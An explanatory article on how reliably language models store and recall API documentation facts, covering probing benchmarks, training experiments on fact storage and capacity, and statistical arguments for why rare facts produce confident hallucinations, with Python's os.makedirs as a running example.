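# Language models as knowledge bases for software interfaces and technical references: what they store and how reliably they recall it

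## What it means to treat a language model as a knowledge base

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust the network's numerical parameters, called weights, until it predicts the text in a very large collection of documents and code well. That collection includes a great deal of software documentation, along with related tutorials, example code and forum answers. Programmers now ask language models things they used to look up in a manual, such as what a function is called, which arguments it takes, or what it does when a file already exists.

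An application programming interface (API) is the set of named functions, classes and options through which one program uses another. People usually look up questions about an API in its reference documentation, a maintained description of every element of the system that the people responsible for it publish for each version. A model answering without documents or search tools can draw only on its weights, and what it can state from them alone is its parametric knowledge. Treating the model as a knowledge base means relying on parametric knowledge as one would rely on the manual. Documentation-augmented generation differs because it places the right page in the prompt for the model to read first. The same distinction applies to other technical references, such as code tables and engineering values.

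### How a fact gets into the weights and out again

During pre-training the model works through a passage token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole passage is the product of these:

p(w₁, …, w_T) = ∏ p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1})

Training lowers the sum of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For example, in the line `os.makedirs(name, mode=0o777, exist_ok=False)`, which describes a Python function, the token after `exist_ok=` is `False`. If the model gives `False` a probability of 0.25, the penalty is about 1.39, and the training step shifts the weights to raise that probability. At 0.99 the penalty is about 0.01, so there is little left to correct. The model stores the default as a tendency to continue this text with `False` rather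 than as a separate record, and the weights that produce this tendency are also used for every other passage.

To retrieve the fact, someone supplies the beginning of a text and the model produces a likely continuation, as it did in training but without the correction. Chat models are trained further to answer questions, but they still predict each token of the answer this way.

What happens inside the network is less certain. In their survey *Memory in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a common hypothesis that attention layers, which let each position draw on earlier text, retrieve information, while feed-forward layers store most of it. On this view, the feed-forward layers work roughly like a table of keys and values, where a pattern in the text triggers a key and the matching value makes certain tokens more likely. They add that the division has exceptions,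 and that it would explain why models are robust on common patterns and fragile on rare facts. The resemblance to a database is loose, because nobody can print out the list of keys.

### Where the idea comes from

In 2019 a "knowledge base" meant a structured store like Wikidata, which holds facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Filling such a store automatically from text took a chain of programs, each of which added errors. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked whether an off-the-shelf language model could be used instead. It would need no fixed schema or human annotation, and would accept any query phrased as a sentence with a gap in it.

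The LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) test turns a known fact into a sentence using a handwritten template such as "[S] was born in [O]", blanks out the object, and has the model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. By LAMA's definition, the model knows the fact if it can predict the missing object. The main score is the share of facts for which the model ranks the right word first. Every answer had to be a single token.

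The best model, Google's BERT-large, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of some 34,000 Wikidata facts. A knowledge base that a relation-extraction program had built from sentences known to state those facts, with generous help in matching names, scored 33.8%. On places and dates of birth and death, BERT-large led by 10.5% to 7.6%. It reached 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, but only 1.4% on birth dates. It was surprising that a model not built to store facts could match a system designed to do so. But both were wrong on about two thirds of the Wikidata facts, an error rate that would be unacceptable in a manual.

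Part of the score also required no knowledge of the subject. Always giving the most frequent answers for each relation would have scored up to 22.0% on the same Wikidata facts. The errors are consistent with this, since BERT-large usually produced a word of the right type even when the word was wrong. For example, the correct completion of "JDK is developed by", a test sentence about the standard Java toolkit, is Oracle. BERT's top five candidates were IBM, Intel, Microsoft, HP and Nokia, all plausible to a reader who doesn't know the answer.

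*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) alters LAMA in two ways. It inserts a negation into each sentence, and it puts a misleading word in front of sentences that BERT-large had completed correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]". *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of the field, reports that BERT's accuracy drops sharply under such changes, and that the model can guess some answers from shallow cues in the wording. Petroni and colleagues had warned that BERT might be reproducing which words occur together. They also argued that LAMA gives a lower bound, because a different template sometimes draws out a fact that the first one missed. Both points seem right, so a LAMA score can overstate or understate what a model stores.

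Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) brought the idea to software engineering in *Prompt-tuned Code Language Model as a Neural Knowledge Base for Type Inference*. Code fragments on the web rarely include fully qualified names, which are the complete names of API elements, including the package that holds them. In `URL url = new URL(content);`, for example, `URL` could mean `java.net.URL` or `com.google.gwt.http.client.URL`. Earlier tools looked up the short name in a dictionary, which their makers had to build by compiling many software projects. Huang and colleagues instead used a fill-in-the-blank test like LAMA's, putting a gap in front of `URL` and having CodeBERT, a model pre-trained on source code, fill it. They called the result a "neural knowledge base", in contrast to the "symbolic" dictionary, and presented it as the first demonstration of this ability for code.

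In that paper, CodeBERT did badly without further training. Training it on a tenth of the libraries' source code raised its accuracy by 0.539 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is hard to say how much of the final performance came from pre-training. A dictionary returns nothing for a name it doesn't contain, which Huang and colleagues count as a failure, and it is reasonable to want to fix it. Their model reached an accuracy of about 0.7 on names and contexts absent from the additional training, but it gave wrong answers in the remaining cases, where a dictionary would have returned nothing. Later in 2022, Huang, Liao and colleagues tested the same hypothesis without extra training on GitHub Copilot, a far larger commercial code model, in *SE Factual Knowledge in Frozen Giant Code Model*.

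### One documentation entry, taken apart

`os.makedirs` creates a directory, along with any missing directories above it. Its entry in the manual for Python's *os* module is a few paragraphs long and contains several kinds of fact. The manual for releases before 3.15 lists three arguments. The release notes for Python 3.15, which came out on 9 October 2026, add a fourth, and a copy of the new manual's source text hosted by the Chromium project shows the full new signature.

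| Kind of fact | Content of the entry |
| --- | --- |
| Name | `makedirs`, in the module `os` |
| Signature (the arguments a function accepts) | `name`, `mode`, `exist_ok`; from 3.15 also `parent_mode`, which callers must pass by keyword |
| Defaults | `mode=0o777`, `exist_ok=False`, `parent_mode=None`; `name` is required |
| Behaviour | Creates missing parent directories; raises `FileExistsError` if the target exists and `exist_ok` is `False`; becomes confused if the path contains `..` |
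| Version history | 3.2 added `exist_ok`; 3.4.1 removed an error over mismatched permissions; 3.6 began accepting path-like objects; 3.7 limited `mode` to the last directory; 3.15 added `parent_mode` |

Only some of this follows from convention. The first argument of `os.mkdir`, which creates a single directory, is called `path`, but in `os.makedirs` the same argument is called `name`. Tutorialspoint's tutorial *Python os.makedirs() Method* incorrectly calls it `path` as well. The mistake doesn't matter in `os.makedirs("logs")`, which passes the argument by position, but `os.makedirs(path="logs")` raises an error. Defaults are also irregular. `os.makedirs` defaults to the permission code `0o777`, which lets everyone read, write and enter the directory, except where the user's settings forbid it. Two functions that create other file-system objects, `os.mkfifo` and `os.mknod`, default to `0o666`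 and `0o600`.

The version history is the hardest part to find outside the manual. For example, `os.makedirs("a/b/c", mode=0o700)` asks for directories that only their owner can open. If none of the three exists, Python 3.6 makes all of them private, while Python 3.7 and later make only `c` private and give `a` and `b` default permissions. The call runs without an error in either case. From Python 3.15, a programmer can restore the old behavior with `parent_mode=mode`. A model trained on code and advice from both periods has been given two different descriptions of the same call, each correct for its own versions of Python.

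### What curated documentation guarantees

A manual does five things that users tend to notice only when they are missing, and these are the criteria for judging a model used as a manual.

Reference documentation is meant to cover every public function, and a missing entry is a defect that someone can report. It also covers what the maintainers don't promise. For example, the entry for `os.listdir`, which lists a directory's contents, includes a note that the order is arbitrary and that it is unspecified whether a file added during the call will appear. The only way to estimate a language model's coverage is to ask it a sample of questions.

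A software reference has a stated version. The 3.6 edition of Python's *os* page is still online beside the current one, so a programmer on an old system can read the description that applies there. A language model's pre-training data mixes text from many releases, much of it without a version label. The data runs up to the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it contains little or nothing.

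Someone is responsible for a manual, though it can still contain errors. In November 2011, Python committer R. David Murray (2011) filed a report on the `os.makedirs` entry, quoting its sentence about directories that already exist and writing, "This is not correct." Another contributor attached patches the following year, and the exchange is still public. A wrong statement in a model's weights has no comparable entry that someone can point to and report.

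The manual also gives everyone the same answer every time. Chat models usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so two people can ask the same question and get different signatures. Finally, a manual can return no result, which is useful information. For example, a search of the index for `os.makedir`, without the final "s", finds no such function. Empty results like this counted against the dictionaries of Java names.

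### Encoding, recall, guessing and abstention

A right answer from a model can come about in more than one way, and so can a wrong one. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, offer definitions that rest only on a model's outputs, which makes them usable on commercial models whose weights are secret. They put each question to the model eight times and grade it as

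g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c and i are the numbers of correct and incorrect responses. A fact is encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one it was trained on. In practice that means g above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks: completing the original passage where it breaks off just before the fact, or answering a question placed at the end of that passage. The model may not reason at length first, since reasoning could produce an answer that was never stored. Recall is stating an encoded fact correctly when the question comes in another form. To count as knowing the fact, the model must score above 0.5 on all four of their questions, two in the original direction and two reversed, with different wordings.

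For `os.makedirs`, the encoding test would show the model the manual page up to `mode=` and check whether it continues with `0o777`. A direct question would ask for the function's default mode, and a reversed question would ask which function in `os` creates missing parent directories. All three are closed-book tests, in which the model cannot look up documents, search or use other tools.

Calderon and colleagues allow that a model can get a fact right without having encoded it, by inferring it from other facts or making an educated guess, and they regard such answers as less reliable. They limit the problem by choosing Wikipedia facts that are hard to guess and do not change over time. API facts are often easy to guess and liable to change. `exist_ok` has two plausible defaults, so a random guess is right half the time, and the effect of `mode` depends on the year. Names follow conventions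 that carry over from one library or language to the next. Programmers rely on these conventions too, so Python 3.15 uses a table of method names from JavaScript, Java, Ruby and C# in its error messages, and someone who tries `push` on a list is pointed to `append`. A guess based on a convention looks the same as recall when it is right, but when it is wrong it is a hallucination, a false statement given as fact. For an API, that means a call to something that does not exist, or one with arguments the function does not accept, like `os.makedirs(path="logs")`.

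Abstention, or saying "I don't know" instead of guessing, is the model's nearest equivalent to an empty search result, and neither of these tests rewards it. LAMA makes the model rank words and gives it no way to decline. The grade g leaves out unattempted answers, so a model that answered correctly once and declined seven times would score a perfect 1. Leaving them out is sensible for finding out what a model has stored, and Calderon and colleagues report that responses that were neither correct nor incorrect made up less than 5% of the total. Someone using the model in place of a manual also needs to know how often it declines when it would otherwise answer wrongly.

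## Training experiments on which facts a model stores

Questioning a trained model can show that it recalls one default value and misses another, but not why, since the person asking rarely knows what the model was trained on. Some researchers therefore write the training text themselves, or count the relevant documents in a public training set, delete them and train again. If recall changes when only the text has changed, the text is the cause. Most of these experiments use invented facts, which a model can't guess by following a convention.

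### Facts a model can recite but not use in an answer

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, part 3.1, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, nearly all picked at random. A program turned these details into a six-sentence biography of each person, drawing each sentence from about 50 templates. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a small set of questions, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", with answers, for half of the people. They tested it on the same questions about the other half. The model had been trained on their biographies but not on any questions about them.

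When each person had a single biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model reproduced the text almost perfectly, getting the first token of an attribute right more than 99% of the time. But it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model more than five times larger, which went through the biographies 1,350 times, did no better. In Calderon and colleagues' terms, the model had encoded nearly all the facts but could recall very few of them. Varying the text improved recall.

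| What the model read about each person | Test questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- |
| One biography, fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words, fixed sentence order | 41% |
| One wording, with the sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read a person's attributes off the model's internal state at several points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding text (born on this date, studied at that university) and not to the person. A question gives only the name, so it lacks the text that would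 trigger the answer. When the model had trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could read all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them.

The entry for `os.makedirs` always lists `name`, `mode` and `exist_ok` in that order. By analogy, a model trained only on that text might learn `exist_ok=False` as the text that follows `mode=0o777,`. It could then complete the page but still give the wrong default when asked for it directly.

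Not every fact needs its own paraphrases, though. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data, and fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about those people stayed the same. Replacing the celebrities with ordinary book text didn't have this effect, so the well-covered facts probably have to be written in a similar form to the poorly covered ones. Reference manuals share a form, so heavily documented libraries may make obscure ones easier to recall.

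Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a BERT-type model, which fills gaps in a text instead of continuing it. It could answer questions about birth dates and majors but mostly failed on attributes made of linked words. For example, it learned to associate "WA" with "Bellevue", but did not associate either with the person. The LAMA test could not have exposed this weakness because it allowed only single-token answers. A fully qualified name such as `java.util.Date` is also made of linked words.

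Models can also recall a fact in one direction but not the other. Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports that models retrieve a person's attributes well but identify the person from those attributes virtually 0% of the time. The equivalent for software is a model that can say what a named function does but can't name the function when given a description. Real text about software partly makes up for this, because tutorials and forum answers often describe the task before naming the function.

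### How many bits a parameter holds

Part 3.3 of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measures how much a model can store. A choice among 2ᵏ equally likely options carries k bits, so a birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities carries about 16. All the attributes of one invented person come to 47.6 bits. The capacity ratio of a model is then

R = [ N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂) ] / P

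N is the number of people, N₀ the 160 million possible names, S₀ the roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations of attributes, and P the number of parameters. p₁ and p₂ are the average penalties (summed −ln p) on a person's name and attributes, respectively. The second term counts all 47.6 bits per person if the model recalls every attribute perfectly (p₂ = 0) and is zero if it assigns equal probability to every combination (p₂ = ln S₀).

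Across models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, the best ratio was consistently about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. After fine-tuning on questions, the models could answer questions about most of this knowledge as well as recite it. Reaching 2 bits per parameter required each fact to appear 1,000 times in training, in any wording. With 100 appearances, the ratio fell to about 1. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

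Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure by a different method. They trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048, so that each string carries 704 bits and has no pattern to learn. They then calculated how many fewer bits it takes to encode the strings with the trained model than without it. This saving grew with the amount of data, then levelled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows the same procedure with random labels on its own family of small models and reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter.

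These figures measure raw storage. Morris and colleagues did not test their models with questions, and a random string cannot be paraphrased to test recall. For a model used as a reference manual, 2 bits is the more relevant figure, though the spread from 0.8 to 3.6 suggests it is probably only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### A million API entries

The same arithmetic gives a rough size for a large software reference. Take a million functions with entries like the one for `os.makedirs`.

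| Part of the entry | Assumption | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full name | A million names out of 10¹³ possible ones, so log₂(10⁷) | 23 |
| Four arguments | Each has a name (1 of 1,000), a type (1 of 16), a default (1 of 32) and a mark for required or optional | 80 |
| Behavior | 60 words at 10 bits each | 600 |
| Version history | Three changes, each with a version number and 10 words | 315 |
| Total | | about 1,000 |

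Ten bits per word is a generous estimate because it treats each word as a random pick from a list of a thousand. At that rate, a million entries contain about a billion bits, which would take 500 million parameters at 2 bits each. They would take about 1.25 billion parameters at the lowest published storage rate and about 280 million at the highest. This range is between 4% and 16% of a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Names and arguments alone would need only about 50 million parameters.

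Capacity therefore doesn't look like the obstacle, and in principle neither is the total amount of training text. If an entry takes 150 tokens, showing a million entries 1,000 times each takes 150 billion tokens, or 1% of the 15 trillion that Morris and colleagues say were used to train a recent model with 8 billion parameters. But in pre-training text, a few functions appear millions of times and most hardly appear at all.

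Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, studied facts that appear only a few times in training. They inserted biographies of 20,000 invented people into a billion-token mixture of mostly web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. Their small model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 exposures. Their test prompt reuses a sentence template from training and stops just before the answer, so it measures whether the model has encoded the fact. Answering a newly worded question would presumably take more exposures.

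Lu and Zhang also trained the same model with 4-bit arithmetic, which takes less computation. The average prediction error on held-out web text rose by only about 2%, but the model needed 1.5 times as many exposures to learn a fact. A developer who tracked only the average error would hardly notice this slower learning.

The surrounding text also affects how many facts a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the training tokens with biographies of other people, so many that each one rarely recurred. The model's capacity for useful facts, seen 100 times each, fell by a factor of 20. At that rate, the million API entries would need 20 billion parameters instead of one billion. The loss came from too little exposure, since it shrank to a factor of 1.3 when the model saw each useful fact 1,000 times. Filler that repeated the same few facts did no harm. Putting a special token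 in front of every useful biography cut the 20-fold loss to a twofold one, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest using a site's domain name in the same way. This would be easy to do for documentation.

Capacity does become the limit when the aim is to store everything. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing all the facts in Wikidata would take about 1 trillion parameters, even with 100 passes over the data. API entries have to share a model's limited capacity with those facts, and pre-training has no mechanism for reserving space for them.

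### Counting documents in real training data

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) was the first large study to connect a model's recall of a fact with how often the fact appears in real training text. For each trivia question, the researchers counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

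The counts are rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of the matching documents, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. People given the background text did best on questions about obscure things, which is evidence against the explanation that those questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the documents caused the better answers. They deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions from a public web collection and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. The new model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. Both models did poorly on questions that had few to begin with.

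They then extended the trend line to estimate how large a model would need to be to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Their introduction gives a quadrillion parameters (10¹⁵), and their detailed analysis gives more than a quintillion (10¹⁸). This thousandfold gap is a reason not to rely on either figure. The forecast also assumes that developers will keep training models on the same text in the same way.

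The general pattern has held up in newer models. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Model size and how well the training data covers the topic together explained 60% of the variation in recall across 16 of the models, and 74% to 94% within a single model family. These results are correlational, and much of the variation between families remains unexplained.

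### How knowledge builds up, and how it gets damaged

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how models learn facts throughout training. They used invented biographies and tested each person's facts in sentence templates that the model had not seen for that person. Learning had three phases. The model first learns which values occur, such as which universities there are, and how often. Its performance then stays flat for a long time, at the level of an ideal guesser who knows these overall frequencies but nothing about any individual. Finally, it begins to connect people with their attributes.

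The flat stretch grows almost in proportion to the number of people. During it, the model develops the attention patterns that link an attribute back to a person's name. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a fresh model the attention patterns of a trained one, the flat stretch disappeared. The stretch was also shorter when some people appeared far more often than others, though the rarest people then took longest to learn. Training on a small group first and adding everyone else later left the model with more knowledge overall. This fits the celebrity result, and it suggests that a model may learn from common functions how to look up facts about functions in general.

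A model in the first or second phase gives the right type of answer but the wrong value, much as BERT named IBM as the developer of the JDK. Later errors are more serious. As soon as the model starts to recall facts about people in its training data, it also starts to give confident wrong attributes for people who are not in that data, though with less confidence than for those who are.

Adding facts to a model after its initial training is hard. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographies of new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing some of the old biographies back in helped only partly. Keeping a model current by training it on each new release of a library's manual carries the same risk.

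Forgetting can be hard to detect, because a model may still partly remember the sentence that taught it a fact after it can no longer answer questions about that fact. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on one fact after another. In 54 cases where they had taught a fact by repeating one statement, the model ended up failing every question about it, yet the statement typically kept 69% of the probability boost from training. Teaching the later facts through varied examples protected the earlier ones, even though the new text didn't mention them.

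### Training a model to study its documents

If variety makes facts retrievable, developers can create it by generating varied text. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model propose ways of studying each document, such as paraphrasing it, quizzing itself or placing events on a timeline. The model then carried out these exercises in writing, and the researchers trained on the resulting text. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and 3,449 deliberately obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia.

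| Training on the relevant articles | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None beyond ordinary pre-training | 7% |
| The articles themselves, repeated | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Active Reading | 66% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity, since the methods that worked better produced less repetitive text. Volume doesn't explain the differences, because each method except the first used about 4 billion words. Coverage doesn't explain them either, because the text from every method contained the answers to most of the questions. Without this training, the same model scored 66% with the right article in its prompt, so here training worked as well as supplying the article. A larger model given the article scored 91%.

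The relevant articles made up only 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many other articles, the score fell substantially, and they had to raise the learning rate 30-fold and mix in ordinary pre-training text to recover it. They trained their final model on a trillion tokens generated from all 6 million articles. This raised the score on the full SimpleQA question set from 7.3% to 23.5%, close to the 24.9% of DeepSeek-V3, which has about 80 times as many parameters.

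Allen-Zhu and Li mention that machine-written paraphrases sometimes contain invented details. An extra hobby in a biography does little harm, but a paraphrased manual page that changes `0o777` to `0o755` teaches the model the wrong default.

### A page read once and a function used everywhere

This evidence suggests that a model is unlikely to recall facts from a manual page that appears only once in its training data. Lu and Zhang saw almost no learning even at eight exposures, and accuracy was 9.7% for the invented people when each was described in only one wording. A larger model is somewhat more likely to recall the facts. Otherwise, the model will probably give the right kind of answer, based on how similar functions usually look.

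A model is much more likely to learn about a function that thousands of programs call, but this advantage doesn't extend to everything in the function's reference entry. Code usually contains calls like `os.makedirs(path, exist_ok=True)`, which show the function's name, its module and the existence of `exist_ok`. They don't show that the default is `False`, because programmers leave an argument out when the default suits them. They also don't show that Python 3.7 changed which directories `mode` applies to. A model can therefore learn to write the usual call correctly from thousands of examples, but learn the defaults and version history only from the much smaller number of texts that state them. Recall of a fact depends on how often that fact appears in the training data, and a count of how often the function appears will overstate this.

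Invented people are in some ways a poor substitute for real documentation. Their attributes are random, whereas API facts follow conventions, so a real model needs fewer bits per entry than the calculation above allows and can sometimes give a right answer that it never stored. The models in the capacity experiments had at most half a billion parameters. Developers of the largest models publish little about their training text, and some may already be rewriting documentation in ways similar to Active Reading. The effects of repetition and variety probably apply to real documentation, since Kandpal and colleagues and Lin and colleagues found them with real documents. It is much less certain that the specific figures of 2 bits and 1,000 exposures apply.

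The biographies also contain only short values, such as a city or a date. Manuals contain many conditional rules, such as that `os.makedirs` raises `FileExistsError` for a directory that already exists unless `exist_ok` is `True`, and none of these experiments measured how well a model retains such rules. The invented people also never change employer between biographies, whereas functions change between releases, so a model that sees more text about a popular function can also see more outdated descriptions of it.

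## Statistical arguments for why rare facts produce confident errors

Some language model errors don't depend on the network. If a fact follows no pattern and the training text never states it, no learner can work it out, even one with perfect memory. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses this observation to derive a lower limit on how often a calibrated language model states falsehoods. The limit is estimated by counting the facts that the training text states exactly once.

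### Estimating what the training text leaves out

Kalai and Vempala assume an idealized setting in which every training document is true, contains at most one fact, and is drawn independently at random from the same source. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help to predict the others. What someone ate for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary, whereas 572 < 120,523 follows from a rule. The model writes new documents without a prompt, and its hallucination rate is the share of them that contain a falsehood.

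The argument needs the probability that the next statement from this source gives a fact the training text has not stated. Statisticians call this the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and which I. J. Good published in 1953, is

missing mass ≈ (number of facts stated exactly once) / n

where n is the total number of statements. To see why it works, take the n statements and set one aside at random. Its fact is new to someone who has read only the others if, and only if, it appears once in the whole set. So the share of one-off statements shows how often a reader of such text still meets something new. Nobody has to know how many facts exist.

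### Why a calibrated model has to guess

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. This is a weak requirement, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average every day meets it. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to language models, calling a model calibrated if the statements it produces with any given probability z occur in real text with probability z on average. Pre-training pushes models towards this, because a model that gives a group of statements too much total probability could lower its training penalty by scaling down that group's probabilities.

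Suppose 20% of future statements will give facts that the training text never stated. A model that only repeated its training text would put all its probability on facts that make up 80% of real text, so it would not be calibrated. A calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. With 99% probability, Kalai and Vempala's simplest result is

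hallucination rate ≥ s − m − 300 F/H − 7/√n

Here s is the Good–Turing estimate, m is the model's miscalibration (zero if it is perfectly calibrated), and F and H are the numbers of possible true and false statements. A nearly calibrated model can keep its error rate at or below s by memorizing its training data and picking an unseen statement at random for a share s of its output. So nobody can prove a much higher minimum error rate for arbitrary facts in general.

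### Default values in a manual

Suppose a library's functions have arbitrary defaults, each one of 32 possible values. The training text states a default 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are the only mention of that function's default. The Good–Turing estimate is that 200/1,000, or 20%, of the defaults stated in similar text will be ones the training text never gave. A calibrated model writing such text would state these unseen defaults at about the same rate and guess one in 32 of them correctly, so about 19.4% of its statements about defaults would be wrong.

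The 1,000 has to be a count of statements. If it is the number of functions, and the text states the defaults of 200 of them only once, the result depends on how often the text repeats the defaults of the other 800.

| Times the text states each of the other 800 defaults | Total statements | Good–Turing estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,800 | 11% |
| 10 | 8,200 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 80,200 | 0.25% |

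These rates apply when people ask about each function as often as it appears in the training text. If they asked about every function equally often, unseen ones would come up more, because the text concentrates on popular functions. People probably look up unfamiliar functions more than familiar ones, so the rates are likely too low for their questions.

At this scale the theorem itself guarantees nothing. With 1,000 statements, 7/√n is 0.22, which exceeds the 20%, and with 31 false values for every true one, 300 F/H is almost 10. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that needs far fewer false alternatives and also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. If the text contained 100 million such statements and a fifth of them appeared only once, this version would guarantee an error rate of at least about 12% for a calibrated model. For a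 yes-or-no default such as `exist_ok`, it guarantees nothing, however many statements the text contains.

Reference documentation also breaks the assumption of random draws, because a manual deliberately lists each default once. If a complete manual were the only training text, every default would appear exactly once and the estimate would be 100%, even though no default was missing. A real model would still make many mistakes, but only because networks rarely learn a fact from a single exposure.

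### How the limit fares in experiments

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of one-off facts went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, so a hallucination rate below the share of one-off facts doesn't contradict the theorem. Small language models fine-tuned on invented biographies followed the same trend. The size of the effect varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns rely only on its direction. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the study for the journal that published it, so it isn't a fully independent check.

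Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training. This cut the hallucination rate of a small T5 model by about 40%. In GPT-2 models, late repetition made hallucination worse, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. Their measure covers text generated without a prompt, so a model can improve by keeping to facts it has learned well, which it can't do when a programmer asks about an obscure function.

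### Producing an answer and judging one

Kalai and colleagues extend the argument beyond arbitrary facts by comparing two tasks, producing a true statement and judging whether a given statement is true. Their judging test consists half of true statements from the source of the training text and half of false ones, which they pick at random from E possible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. They prove that, for any model,

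error rate when producing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − m

where V is the number of valid statements and m is again a measure of miscalibration. Take a single unseen default with 32 possible values. The model gives each value a probability of 1/32, which is below 1/31, so as a judge it rejects them all. It is right about every false statement and wrong about every true one, which is half the test. Twice one half, less 1/31, is 96.8%. The model's real error rate when it has to name the default is 31/32, or 96.9%, so the inequality is almost exact here.

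API names are different because they follow conventions. Suppose a convention gives the right name for 70% of unseen functions, and each of the rest has one of thousands of other names. A judge that accepts only the conventional name is wrong about 30% of the true statements and almost none of the false ones, so it is wrong on 15% of the test. A calibrated model would therefore get at least about 30% of these names wrong. If the names were arbitrary, it would get close to 100% wrong. Conventions make most unseen names guessable, but they also make the remaining errors, such as `os.makedirs(path="logs")`, look right.

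References to books and articles seem to count against the argument. Models have often invented them, although few publications should appear only once in training text, since authors' web pages and several indexes usually list them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reply that the theorem gives only a minimum error rate, and that a neural network stores facts less reliably than a database filled from the same text. Popular API documentation is probably similar, since many sites copy it. Many wrong answers about documented functions would then come from weak learning of facts in the training text, and the Good–Turing estimate doesn't measure those errors.

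### When a guess is worth making

Developers train chat models further after pre-training, and such a model can decline to answer. Whether it should depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs k points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − k(1 − p) = p(1 + k) − k

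This is greater than 0 only when p > k/(1+k). With no penalty the threshold is 0, so any guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 puts it at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The 2025 paper pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3, which the 2026 article uses.)

A model that is 70% sure of a conventional name should give it if k is 1 and decline if k is 3. The right k depends on the kind of fact. A call to a function that doesn't exist usually fails at once and does little harm. A wrong claim about which directories `mode` applies to can leave private files readable without any error message. An invented package name can be worse, because an attacker may have registered it.

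### Tests that reward guessing

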